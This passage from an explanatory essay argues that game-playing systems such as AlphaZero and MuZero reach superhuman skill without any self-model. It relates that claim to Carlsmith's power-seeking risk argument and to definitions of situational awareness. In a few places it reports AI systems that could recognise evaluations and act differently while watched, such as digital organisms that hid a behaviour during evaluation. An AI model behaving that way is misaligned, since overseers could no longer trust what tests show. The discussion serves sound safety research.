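# Superhuman game-playing and control systems that have no model of themselves

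## The claim and the terms it uses

AlphaZero is a program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It plays all three at a superhuman level, yet nothing in its design appears to represent the fact that it is a program. DeepMind, the artificial intelligence company that built it, described it in a 2017 preprint. At each turn in Go, AlphaZero's neural network (a large mathematical function with parameters adjusted by training) takes in 17 grids of numbers. Sixteen of them mark the two players' stones in the current position and the seven before it, and the last gives the colour of the player to move. The network outputs a probability for each possible move and a number estimating the game's result. No grid contains information about DeepMind, the computers the program runs on, or the people who could switch it off.

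The evidence for calling AlphaZero "superhuman" is indirect. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested it against other programs, not people. After eight hours of training, its Go rating passed that of AlphaGo Lee, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The finished version then won 60 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo Lee. In chess it lost none of 100 games to Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer championship. Chess programs had by then been stronger than any human for many years, so we can safely infer that AlphaZero would beat people too.

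### Reinforcement learning in a small game

AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The program that chooses one player's moves is the *agent*, and the pile and the opponent make up its *environment*. An *action* is removing one or two stones, and the *reward* is the number that scores the outcome, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

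A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. A beginner's policy might be to toss a coin whenever both moves are possible. A *value function* predicts the total reward that will follow from a situation if a given policy governs the play. Suppose that both players toss coins:

- With one stone left, the player to move takes it and wins, so the value is +1.
- With two left, the player takes both and wins half the time, and otherwise leaves the last stone to the opponent. The value is 0.
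- With three left, the player leaves either two stones, a position worth 0 to the opponent, or one, which is worth +1 to the opponent and therefore −1 to the player. The average is −0.5.
- With four left, the same sum gives +0.25.

An agent can use these values to find a better policy than the coin. From a pile of four, taking one stone leaves the opponent with three, worth −0.5 to them, while taking two leaves them with two, worth 0. The agent therefore takes one stone, which is correct because a player who faces three stones loses to any competent opponent. The agent can then recalculate the values for the improved policy, improve the policy again, and repeat until the values settle at −1 for every pile that is a multiple of three and +1 for every other pile.

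To make that comparison, the agent had to work out that taking one stone from four leaves three. A *world model* is an agent's internal means of predicting what follows from an action. Some agents manage without one. For example, a program could record how often each move from each pile came before a win. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game, which serve as its world model. MuZero, a successor that DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns its own world model.

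In *self-play*, the agent learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. In the stone game, it can use one list of values to pick the moves for both sides, so every finished game gives it a win and a loss to learn from. AlphaZero played 44 million self-play games of chess in nine hours.

Training is also distinct from use. During training, the results of games change the numbers that the agent stores. In use, the agent consults those numbers without changing them. The agent can also behave differently in the two stages. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero vary its moves during training and added random noise to its search so that it would explore. In the matches against Stockfish and its other opponents, it always chose the move that its search had favoured most.

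The finished player for the stone game is a list with one number for each size of pile, and no entry refers to the list itself. A person who has to move from a pile of three, six or nine will always lose to it.

### What the games are supposed to prove

The claim is that game-playing programs prove a system can be highly competent at a task without any knowledge of itself.

The claim is about what is possible, so one true case is enough to establish it. The stone player would do if its game were less trivial. Go is a better case because it has far too many positions to list, so a program has to generalise from positions it has met to new ones. If AlphaZero does this with no knowledge of itself, then not all high competence depends on self-knowledge. Some particular kinds of competence might still depend on it, and one game cannot settle whether they do. We would need further premises about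 how running a company or planning a military campaign resembles a game to conclude that AI could also become superhuman at such work while knowing nothing about itself.

"Knowledge of itself" is also too vague to test. It could mean a robot's record of the length of its own legs, a program's prediction of its own next move, a poker player's estimate of what its betting reveals, or a system's knowledge that it is an AI trained and overseen by a particular company. The last of these is called *situational awareness*. All four are kinds of *self-model*, the general term for any representation a system has of itself, and a system can have one without the others.

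A system has usable information about itself if it contains that information and the information affects what it does. A payroll program that stores its own version number and uses it to decide which files it can open meets both conditions. The same conditions apply to more elaborate systems, and we can check them without settling whether a system is conscious.

### Planning without strategic awareness

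The claim matters because one prominent argument about catastrophic risk from AI concerns systems that understand their place in the world. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out this argument in six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems of a certain powerful kind; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so and still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some of the deployed systems will seek power, with very damaging results; (5) this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control of its future; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10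 per cent.

Everything after the first premise is about the "certain powerful kind" of system, which Carlsmith defines by three properties.

A system has **advanced capability** if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at a high level, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system does not have to match humans at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together, as long as they can automate the tasks more or less fully.

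A system does **agentic planning** if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Carlsmith's example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Such a planner uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criterion. The system can use any algorithm, as long as its internal workings are close enough to this description to justify the same predictions of its behaviour. Carlsmith does not require it to plan all the time, have long-term goals, or be able to modify itself.

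A system has **strategic awareness** if the models it uses in planning are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. In Carlsmith's rough test, a strategically aware planner could answer certain questions about as well as a human can, such as what would happen if it had access to more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also have to use the same models to make its plans. Strategic awareness comes in degrees.

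Strategic awareness is similar to situational awareness but not identical. Carlsmith defines strategic awareness in terms of power and its effects, which a system could in principle represent as a historian does, without representing itself. But both of his test questions contain "I" or an equivalent. To answer the one about being turned off, a system needs some representation of itself as something people can turn off.

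Carlsmith counts MuZero, AlphaZero and AlphaGo as agentic planners, since each uses a model of a game to choose actions for their expected consequences. He also includes various self-driving cars, as far as he understands them, but excludes thermostats and forest fires. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, qualifies, because it carries out long and flexible strategies but may do so without representing their long-term consequences.

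AlphaGo, however, lacks strategic awareness, because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks that self-driving cars lack it too, though he says he has not investigated them. He does not say the same of AlphaZero or MuZero, but his reason applies to them too. AlphaZero's world model consists of the rules of a board game, and MuZero's predictions concern the game it is playing. So a system can plan, in a fairly demanding sense of the word, without any grasp of the situation in which it is planning.

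AlphaGo outperforms the best humans, but skill at Go brings very little power, so on Carlsmith's definition AlphaGo lacks advanced capability too. To count against his argument, a system would need advanced capability without strategic awareness. If such systems were common and cheap to build, the second premise would weaken, because developers would have less reason to build the kind of system he worries about. Carlsmith expects strategically aware planners mainly because they seem useful for work that people want done, and he writes that if they turned out not to be uniquely useful, it would be "a substantial source of comfort".

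### Closed and open-ended tasks

Two terms help to distinguish tasks like Go from tasks like business strategy. A *closed task* has fixed rules, a fixed set of actions and a defined score. Chess as AlphaZero plays it is about as closed as a task can be. Silver and colleagues gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, encoded every possible move as one of 4,672 actions, and scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. They also stopped training games that exceeded a certain length and counted them as draws, so that every game had a result.

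An *open-ended task* is one in which the relevant facts, the possible actions and the measure of success are not fixed in advance. One example is creating and selling profitable products, which Carlsmith lists among the tasks people care about. A rival may release a better product or a regulator may change the law, and no list drawn up at the start would contain every such event. The seller's possible actions can't all be listed either, since they include cutting the price, redesigning the product, hiring a lawyer and giving up. The measure of success is also open to dispute, because increasing this year's profit may conflict with protecting the firm's reputation. The seller may itself be one of the relevant facts if customers respond differently to an offer once they learn that an AI made it, whereas in Go a stone has the same effect whoever places it.

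The distinction is one of degree, and a task can be open-ended in some respects but not others. A self-driving car has few actions, mainly steering, braking and accelerating, but no one can list in advance everything that might appear on the road. Most of the tasks in Carlsmith's account of advanced capability are open-ended in all three respects.

AlphaZero is more tied to closed tasks than its range across three games may suggest, because its generality lies in the learning method. Silver and colleagues applied that method to Go, chess and shogi with almost the same settings, but they trained a separate copy for each game, starting each time from random parameters. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, says the network design may have some element of general learning, but notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

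## How AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network that evaluates a position in a single pass with a search that tries continuations and corrects the network's first estimate. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and reports larger matches than the preprint did a year earlier.

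### The network

In chess, the input to the network is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids of numbers, listed in the preprint by Silver and colleagues. Fourteen grids describe a single position. Six show where the player to move has pieces, with one grid for each type of piece, six do the same for the opponent, and two record whether the position has occurred before, because threefold repetition is a draw. The network receives these fourteen grids for the current position and each of the previous seven, for a total of 112. The other seven grids give the colour of the player to move, the number of moves played, each player's remaining castling rights, and the number of moves without progress, because fifty such moves are also a draw.

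The grids pass through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. The last layers produce the network's policy, which is the set of move probabilities, and its value, which is the estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. AlphaZero sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

### The search

AlphaZero's search builds a tree of possible continuations. The current position is the root, each move is a branch, and each branch leads to the position that the move produces. The tree grows through *simulations*, 800 of them for each move during training. A simulation has four steps:

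1. Starting from the root, AlphaZero picks a move with a selection rule, uses the rules of the game to work out the next position, and picks again from there. It continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It runs the network on the new position, which gives a probability for each move and a value. If the game is over at that point, it uses the actual result instead of the network's value.
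3. It adds the position to the tree and stores the probabilities with it.
4. It goes back along the path to the root. For every move on the path, it raises the count of visits by one and updates the average value, treating a good result for one player as a bad result for the other.

The selection rule has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves that the search has hardly tried. It gives each move the score

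Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

and picks the move with the highest score. Q is the average value from the simulations that went through the move, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all the moves in that position. The 2018 article describes the rule only in words. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, gave it as a formula and took its constants over from AlphaZero. The factor c rises slowly with N, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

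Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three sensible moves. Then √N is 10, and c is about 1.25.

| Move | Q | P | n | c · P · √N / (1 + n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.60 | 79 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

For B the sum is 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.35 × 10 / 20, or about 0.72. That is the highest score, so the next simulation explores B, even though A has the better average. If B's average stayed at 0.50, the search would pick B twenty times in a row before A overtook it. If one of those simulations found a strong reply to B, the average would drop and the search would return to A sooner. Move C has had only two visits, but the search doesn't choose it yet because the network gave it a probability of 0.05 and both visits led to poor evaluations.

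If the search stopped after these 100 simulations, AlphaZero would play A, because in a match it plays the move with the most visits. More simulations can change the choice. Silver and colleagues published snapshots of one search from a game against Stockfish, at stages between a hundred and a million simulations. AlphaZero considered moving a pawn to c6 but eventually moved a pawn to d5.

For at least four decades, the strongest chess programs had used alpha-beta search, which scores a move by the evaluation of the position reached if both players then choose their best available moves. One badly mistaken evaluation can therefore decide the move. AlphaZero instead averages the evaluations of all the positions searched below a move, and in the preprint Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors tend to cancel out in the average. They offer this as a possible reason the method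 works with a neural network, whose evaluations are more flexible than a hand-written formula but can also contain spurious errors.

### Learning from self-play

This search gives AlphaZero a better policy than its network has alone, and the network learns from the difference. During self-play, the program searches before every move and records the share of visits that each candidate move received, which in the example above is 0.79 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.02 for C. When the game ends, it also records the result z for each position, which is +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.

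Training then adjusts the network's parameters, a little at a time, to reduce a number called the *loss*:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large parameters

Here v is the network's value for the position, π is a move's share of the visits, p is the network's probability for that move, and the sum runs over all moves. Suppose the network gave the example position a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win. The first term is 0.9 squared, or 0.81, and training will raise the network's value for similar positions. The second term is about 0.66. It would fall to its minimum of 0.58 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares exactly, so training moves the probability of A up from 0.60 towards 0.79 and that of B down from 0.35 towards 0.19.

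After many such adjustments, the network can immediately predict what the search previously took 100 simulations to find. The next search starts from this better prediction and improves on it again. AlphaZero always uses the latest parameters to play its training games, whereas its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, adopted a new version of the network only if it beat the current best one by a margin of 55 per cent.

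The network learns a value that predicts how games between copies of the current program will turn out, so in one sense it is a prediction about the program itself.

### Training scale and results

In the 2018 article, Silver and colleagues trained each network for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), to play the training games and 16 of a newer generation to adjust the network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The chess network overtook Stockfish after 4 hours, and the shogi network overtook Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, after 2 hours. In Go, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours. In the preprint, this took 8 hours, with four times as many chips adjusting the network. Repeated training runs reached similar strength.

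Each program had three hours per game, plus 15 seconds for every move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2 per cent of its shogi games against Elmo and 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues also ran chess matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against one with a strong library of opening moves, and from twelve common human openings. AlphaZero won all of these too.

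AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than its opponents, about 60,000 per second in chess against Stockfish's 60 million. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, and it won 46 per cent of its shogi games against Elmo with a hundredth of the time. The quality of the network's judgement, rather than the amount of calculation, seems to explain most of this, which is why the network's contents matter to the question of self-knowledge. Nobody set its many parameters by hand, so they could hold hidden knowledge that a program checking millions of positions against a formula would have little room for.

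### MuZero's learned world model

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game in three places. It uses them to work out the position after a move, to know which moves are legal, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero does most of this with learned functions, so it can also play games whose rules nobody has given it. Schrittwieser and colleagues built it from three parts:

- The representation function takes the recent observations, such as the last few board positions, and turns them into a set of numbers called a *hidden state*.
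- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the reward it predicts for that action and a new hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

To consider a move and a reply to it, MuZero first runs the representation function on the real board. It then applies the dynamics function to the resulting hidden state and the move, and again to the new hidden state and the reply. The prediction function evaluates each hidden state. MuZero selects moves within the search and counts visits as AlphaZero does, but it uses the real board only to compute the hidden state at the root.

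MuZero trains all three functions together on stretches of games it has played. It runs the representation function on the first position of the stretch and then applies the dynamics function five times, using the actions it took in the game. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the reward it received, and the predicted policy with the share of visits the search gave each action. In board games, it compares the predicted value with the final result, and there is no separate reward to predict. In video games, where points arrive throughout, it compares the predicted value with the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after them.

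No part of the loss compares a hidden state with the real board, so the hidden state can leave out anything that does not help predict reward, policy and value. This property is related to value equivalence. The hidden state can also represent the game in a form no human player would recognise. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

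MuZero receives some help with the rules. At the root of the search, it gets a list of legal moves from the game and ignores all others. Further down the tree it has no such list, but it soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where MuZero is trained to keep predicting the same value. For chess, its input includes the last 100 positions instead of eight, so that it can learn to predict draws correctly.

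The designers also tested MuZero on 57 games for the Atari 2600, a video game console. For these games, MuZero's input is the last 32 screen images and its last 32 actions. They included the actions because pressing a button may have no visible effect, whereas a move in chess always shows on the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it slightly exceeded AlphaZero, despite its smaller network (16 blocks of layers instead of 20). Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the score of human testers. It beat R2D2, the previous best program, in 42 of those games. But it scored below the human testers in six, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored zero and the testers averaged 4,753 points.

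Schrittwieser and colleagues varied MuZero's search time to measure how much the search contributes. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to ten seconds per move, although its training searches had lasted about a tenth of a second. These long searches worked as well with MuZero's learned model as AlphaZero's did with the true rules. In the Atari games, more search helped only a little, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. MuZero played those games well even when it followed its network's policy without searching. The researchers suggest that the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

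### Where the learned model goes wrong

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far MuZero has worked out the rules of each game for itself, as its results might suggest. The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three tasks were deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always had the same effect. The researchers could therefore calculate the true reward for any sequence of actions and compare it with the reward that MuZero's model predicted.

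The first test used the sequences of actions that MuZero itself would choose. Predictions a step or two ahead were almost perfect, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even though the horizon was short (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout) and the same as in training. So the model did not fully meet the aim of its training, even on MuZero's own behaviour.

He and colleagues next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The error in the predicted reward was larger for less likely sequences in all three tasks and at every stage of training they examined. Most of these sequences are foolish, so accurate predictions about them may not matter. They therefore also tested whether the model from one stage of training could evaluate the same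 agent's policy from another stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent learned later. The effect was less clear in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

These errors limit how much MuZero can gain from planning. He and colleagues replaced the network's policy in the search with equal probabilities for all actions, so that the policy no longer guided the search. They also removed the value network and estimated values by playing on at random inside the model, which isolated the model's own contribution. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. When the researchers restored the network's policy, planning improved modestly on the policy alone in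 Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

He and colleagues conclude that the network's policy not only saves time in MuZero but also keeps the search among actions that MuZero has often taken, where the model is accurate. This may also explain how MuZero could benefit from long searches in Go, which its policy also guided. However, the researchers studied tasks much simpler than Go and did not examine a Go model.

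MuZero's model is most accurate about MuZero's own behaviour, but this does not require it to represent MuZero. Any model that learned from one player's games would show the same pattern when predicting games of a very different kind. The finding does show that the world model is narrow even within the game, since it covers only the parts of the game that MuZero has reached in its own play, and only as they affect the score.

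### What researchers have found inside the networks

A network's design limits what it can learn, but researchers have to study its *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next, to find out what it has learned. A common tool is the *probe*, a simple formula that researchers fit to the activations to predict some fact about the input. If a probe correctly predicts whether a player still has both bishops, even in positions that weren't used to fit it, then the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

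In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied probes to each of the 20 layers in the main body of AlphaZero's chess network, at many points during its training. For each concept they tested, they used about 100,000 positions from human games. Some concepts came from Stockfish's formula for evaluating positions, such as king safety and piece mobility. The researchers wrote another 116, including forks, pins and arrangements of pawns. They also fitted probes directly to the input grids and to random numbers, to check that a successful probe reflected something the network had computed.

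Many human chess concepts were easier to decode from AlphaZero's activations than from its input, although it had never trained on human games. The network seems to have learned them because they help predict who will win. Many appeared at about the same point early in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. At first, its evaluations depended mainly on the number and value of the pieces, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way. What the network learned matched human concepts closely but not completely, since the probes could not fully reconstruct all of them.

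A probe shows that information is present in the network, but McGrath and colleagues stress that it cannot show whether the network uses it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) represented a concept as a direction in the space of activations. When they strengthened the activations in that direction, AlphaZero's moves became more like those the concept recommends, which is better evidence that the network acts on such concepts.

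Schut and colleagues were mainly looking for chess knowledge humans do not have. They took positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play the search selected with worse lines it had rejected. They then looked for candidate concepts in the activations. Each candidate was a direction that used as few activations as possible and gave the selected line a higher score than the rejected lines at every step.

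Two tests then removed most of the candidates. In the first, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero studied positions that illustrated a concept, and the researchers kept the concept only if this version then did better on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. In the second, the researchers kept a concept only if it was easier to build using activations from AlphaZero's games than using those from top human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

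Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts. After studying examples of AlphaZero's moves, all four found its choices more often than before. In one position, most players would capture with the rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Although the sample is very small, the result suggests that AlphaZero uses ideas about chess that human players had not worked out but can learn.

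Researchers have also asked whether a chess network looks ahead on its own, without a tree search. Much of this work uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that Leela's network learns to compute future moves internally, and they identified parts of the network that deal with particular pieces. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

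*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that even when a chess network can look ahead, its learned priors (general tendencies to favour some moves over others) can override the look-ahead. This makes it harder to predict what a network will do from a computation that researchers have found inside it.

Researchers have done less of this work on other games than on chess. Schut and colleagues cite 2022 studies of the concepts in networks that play Go and the board game Hex. Du (2023) studied Leela Zero, a superhuman Go program, by reading out a prediction from each intermediate layer as if it were the last. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* notes that this study only measured how much the layers' predictions diverged.

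### What the inputs and losses leave out

All the knowledge that these studies found concerns the game. The inputs and losses give a good reason to expect this. As with the Go grids, nothing in the chess grids, in MuZero's inputs or in either program's loss refers to the following subjects:

- Training. No input marks a position as part of a training game or a match. The switch from varied moves to the most-visited one happens in the code around the network.
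- Hardware. The grids for a given position are the same whatever chips the program runs on.
- Operators. The opponent appears only as pieces on the board, so the network cannot tell a person from Stockfish or a copy of itself except through their moves. The people who run the program do not appear at all.
- Shutdown. No result of a game stands for somebody switching the program off.

The view that AlphaZero and MuZero have no model of themselves as programs is an inference from these omissions, and the probing studies did not test it. McGrath and colleagues defined every concept as a function of the board position, which excludes facts about the program. Schut and colleagues looked for directions that separate better lines of play from worse ones, and Cruz looked for information about future positions. An ordinary probe also could not detect a fact such as "this player is a computer program",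 because a probe learns by comparing positions where the answer differs, and this fact is equally true in every position. A direct test would need a different method, perhaps one that varied some fact about the program and checked whether anything in the network varied with it.

For the four subjects in the list, the inference is strong even without such a test. AlphaZero's network starts from random parameters and can acquire information only through its inputs and the errors that training corrects. Even if a pattern in the parameters happened to match a fact about one of these subjects, nothing in training would favor keeping it or using it to choose a move.

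The programs do, however, contain some usable information about themselves. The visit counts in the search tree record the program's own computation, and the program uses them to choose what to explore next. In the Atari games, MuZero also uses its last 32 actions to choose its next one.

DeepMind cut off very long training games for convenience and counted them as draws. AlphaZero's chess network receives the number of moves played so far as an input, so it may have learned that games beyond a certain length end in a draw, even though chess has no such rule. This possibility doesn't appear necessary to explain the program's play. Even if the network did learn this, it would not thereby know that it had been trained, because nothing in its inputs and results would distinguish DeepMind's limit from a rule of the game.

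## Four things a model of oneself can be

AlphaZero's network predicts how games between copies of the program will end, but its inputs contain nothing about its training, hardware or operators. Whether such a program has a model of itself depends on which of four things the phrase means: a body model, self-prediction, an own-strategy model or situational awareness.

Two tests apply to all four. The first is to change a fact about the system and see whether something inside it changes to match. If so, the system contains information about itself. The second is to change that internal record but not the fact, and see whether the system behaves as though the altered record were true. If so, it uses the information.

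### Bodies, forecasts and reputations

A *body model* represents a system's own physical shape, motors and dynamics (how it moves when its motors push). It can be a single number, though robots that walk or grasp need far more. Suppose a wheeled robot stores the circumference of its wheels, 20 centimetres, and so turns them five times to travel a metre. If someone fits wheels with a circumference of 25 centimetres, the robot will travel 1.25 metres instead. A robot that detects the error and corrects the number to 25 updates its record to match its body. If someone enters 25 while the old wheels are still on, the robot will turn them only four times and stop 20 centimetres short, which shows that it uses the record.

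*Self-prediction* is a representation of the system's own future choices or results. In the stone-taking game, a pile of four has a value of +0.25 if both players choose moves by tossing coins, and +1 once the program has learned to play both sides well. The pile is the same, so its value must also depend on how the players choose moves. Researchers could look for self-prediction in a larger system by changing how it plays, letting it learn from the new games, and checking whether its forecasts for the same positions change with its results.

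Some tasks are hard without self-prediction. *At Human Speed* (2018) describes agents that play the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* with a delay of up to five 50-millisecond steps between choosing an action and carrying it out. Their performance dropped sharply as the delay grew. At the longest delay, an agent choosing a kick needs to know where its character will be a quarter of a second later, which depends partly on actions it has already chosen but not yet performed. In theory, the agent's description of its situation has to include the queue of these pending actions. An agent is predicting its own results if it uses the queue to work out where its character will be, but not if it only stores the queue.

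An *own-strategy model* represents the system's policy as other players could infer it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program checks its last 100 throws and finds 60 rocks. It predicts that an observant opponent will now play paper, so it plays scissors. A program that had only detected that its opponent often plays paper would also play scissors, but it would have a model of the opponent instead. The program with an own-strategy model should play scissors even before the opponent has played any paper, and should no longer have that reason to play scissors against a new opponent who has not seen the 100 throws. Poker players face the same problem when a bet reveals something about their cards.

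### Situational awareness

Situational awareness is usable knowledge of being a particular AI system, of the training that produced it and of the people who oversee it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, define it for large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. A model is situationally aware if:

1. it knows in technical detail, about as well as a human engineer, how developers train, test and deploy models like it;
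2. it can recognise which of these stages it is currently in, where the stages differ enough to tell apart;
3. this knowledge is *self-locating*, meaning that the model knows the facts apply to itself.

In their example of missing self-locating knowledge, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that the actor must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be that actor. A language model could similarly know how developers test models for safety, and even which answers would score well, without applying any of this to the test it is taking.

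In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues define the three conditions as behaviour an examiner could check. A model knows a fact if it answers "yes" when asked whether the fact is true, however the question is phrased. It recognises its stage if it can correctly classify any input as coming from training or testing. Its knowledge is self-locating if it produces an output whenever it knows that output would earn the highest reward. The researchers do not claim that this formalisation is particularly good. Its last part seems to test both knowledge and the pursuit of reward, since Pitt might remember who he is and still refuse the medicine.

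Their experiments tested whether language models can act on facts from training that the current prompt does not mention, which is one ingredient of situational awareness. They trained the models further on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. The models saw no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then asked how Pangolin would respond to a question about the weather, without mentioning German. The models failed when each description appeared in only one wording, but partly succeeded when the training data contained 300 paraphrases of it, and larger models did better. They also partly succeeded when the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for example by the company that made it. A model that passes this test has acted on a stored fact about a character in the prompt, but it need not have recognised that character as itself.

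José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, distinguishes knowledge of the world from knowledge of oneself as a thing in the world. The first kind lets a model predict how a customer will react to a rude letter. The second includes the facts that it is a language model on particular servers, that copies of it may exist, and that there are ways to make more. In 2023, Ricón granted that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could explain how language models work, but he counted this as knowledge of the world. Even a fact about the model's own type, such as "Language models of this type keep no memory between conversations", is knowledge of the world until the model applies it to itself.

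Even one use of knowledge about oneself is a minimal example of situational awareness. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to remind them of something next week, and the chatbot suggests writing it down because it will not remember the conversation. If the chatbot is using knowledge of itself, it should stop giving this advice once its developers add a memory and tell it about the change.

This chatbot knows far less than an engineer does, so it does not meet Berglund and colleagues' full definition. It fits more easily into the account by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which treats situational awareness as a skill that ranges from basic to advanced. The skill is to identify which general knowledge is relevant to the system itself and its circumstances, and to use that knowledge in choosing actions. An advanced system could use knowledge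 of which behaviour its supervisors want, what hardware it runs on, what data it was probably trained on, and how people might deploy other copies of it. Ngo and colleagues stress that behavioural tests can measure this skill, and that it differs from awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

Berglund and colleagues took the term "situational awareness" from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. Ricón quotes her spectrum, which runs from the simple programs that control minor characters in video games, through GPT-3 (a language model from 2020), laboratory mice and dogs, to schoolchildren. Mice may have some sense of themselves as distinct from the humans who handle them, but they have no idea what an experiment is. They have a little situational awareness on Cotra's scale, but they completely fail Berglund and colleagues' first condition.

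Tests of behaviour can also give the wrong answer. In a revised version of their paper, Ngo and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of questions about its own architecture and training. But a program that prints its version number also gives a correct answer about itself, even though changing the number would change nothing else the program does. Cotra compares such shallow self-knowledge to memorising that 2 + 2 = 4 rather than learning rules that also work for unfamiliar sums. Ngo and colleagues are likewise mainly concerned with systems that reliably use information about themselves without being prompted to.

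Unprompted behaviour can also wrongly suggest that a system has a model of itself. Ngo and colleagues mention a 2001 experiment in which digital organisms, small programs that reproduce and evolve inside a computer, evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. They could do this by responding to any detectable difference between the two settings, without representing one of them as an evaluation or themselves as its subject.

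Language models have gained situational awareness since these definitions appeared. Berglund and colleagues judged that models at the level of GPT-3, without further training as assistants, had weak situational awareness at best. *The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) says that leading models now reliably recognise themselves as AI systems and are beginning to distinguish contexts such as evaluation and deployment, though the studies it cites for this date from 2024. It describes five levels of situational awareness, of which the lowest is recognising oneself as an AI and the highest includes predicting one's own behaviour and reasoning about what one would do in other circumstances. This order may suit language models, but AlphaZero predicts some of its own behaviour without recognising itself as an AI.

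### AlphaZero's predictions about its own play

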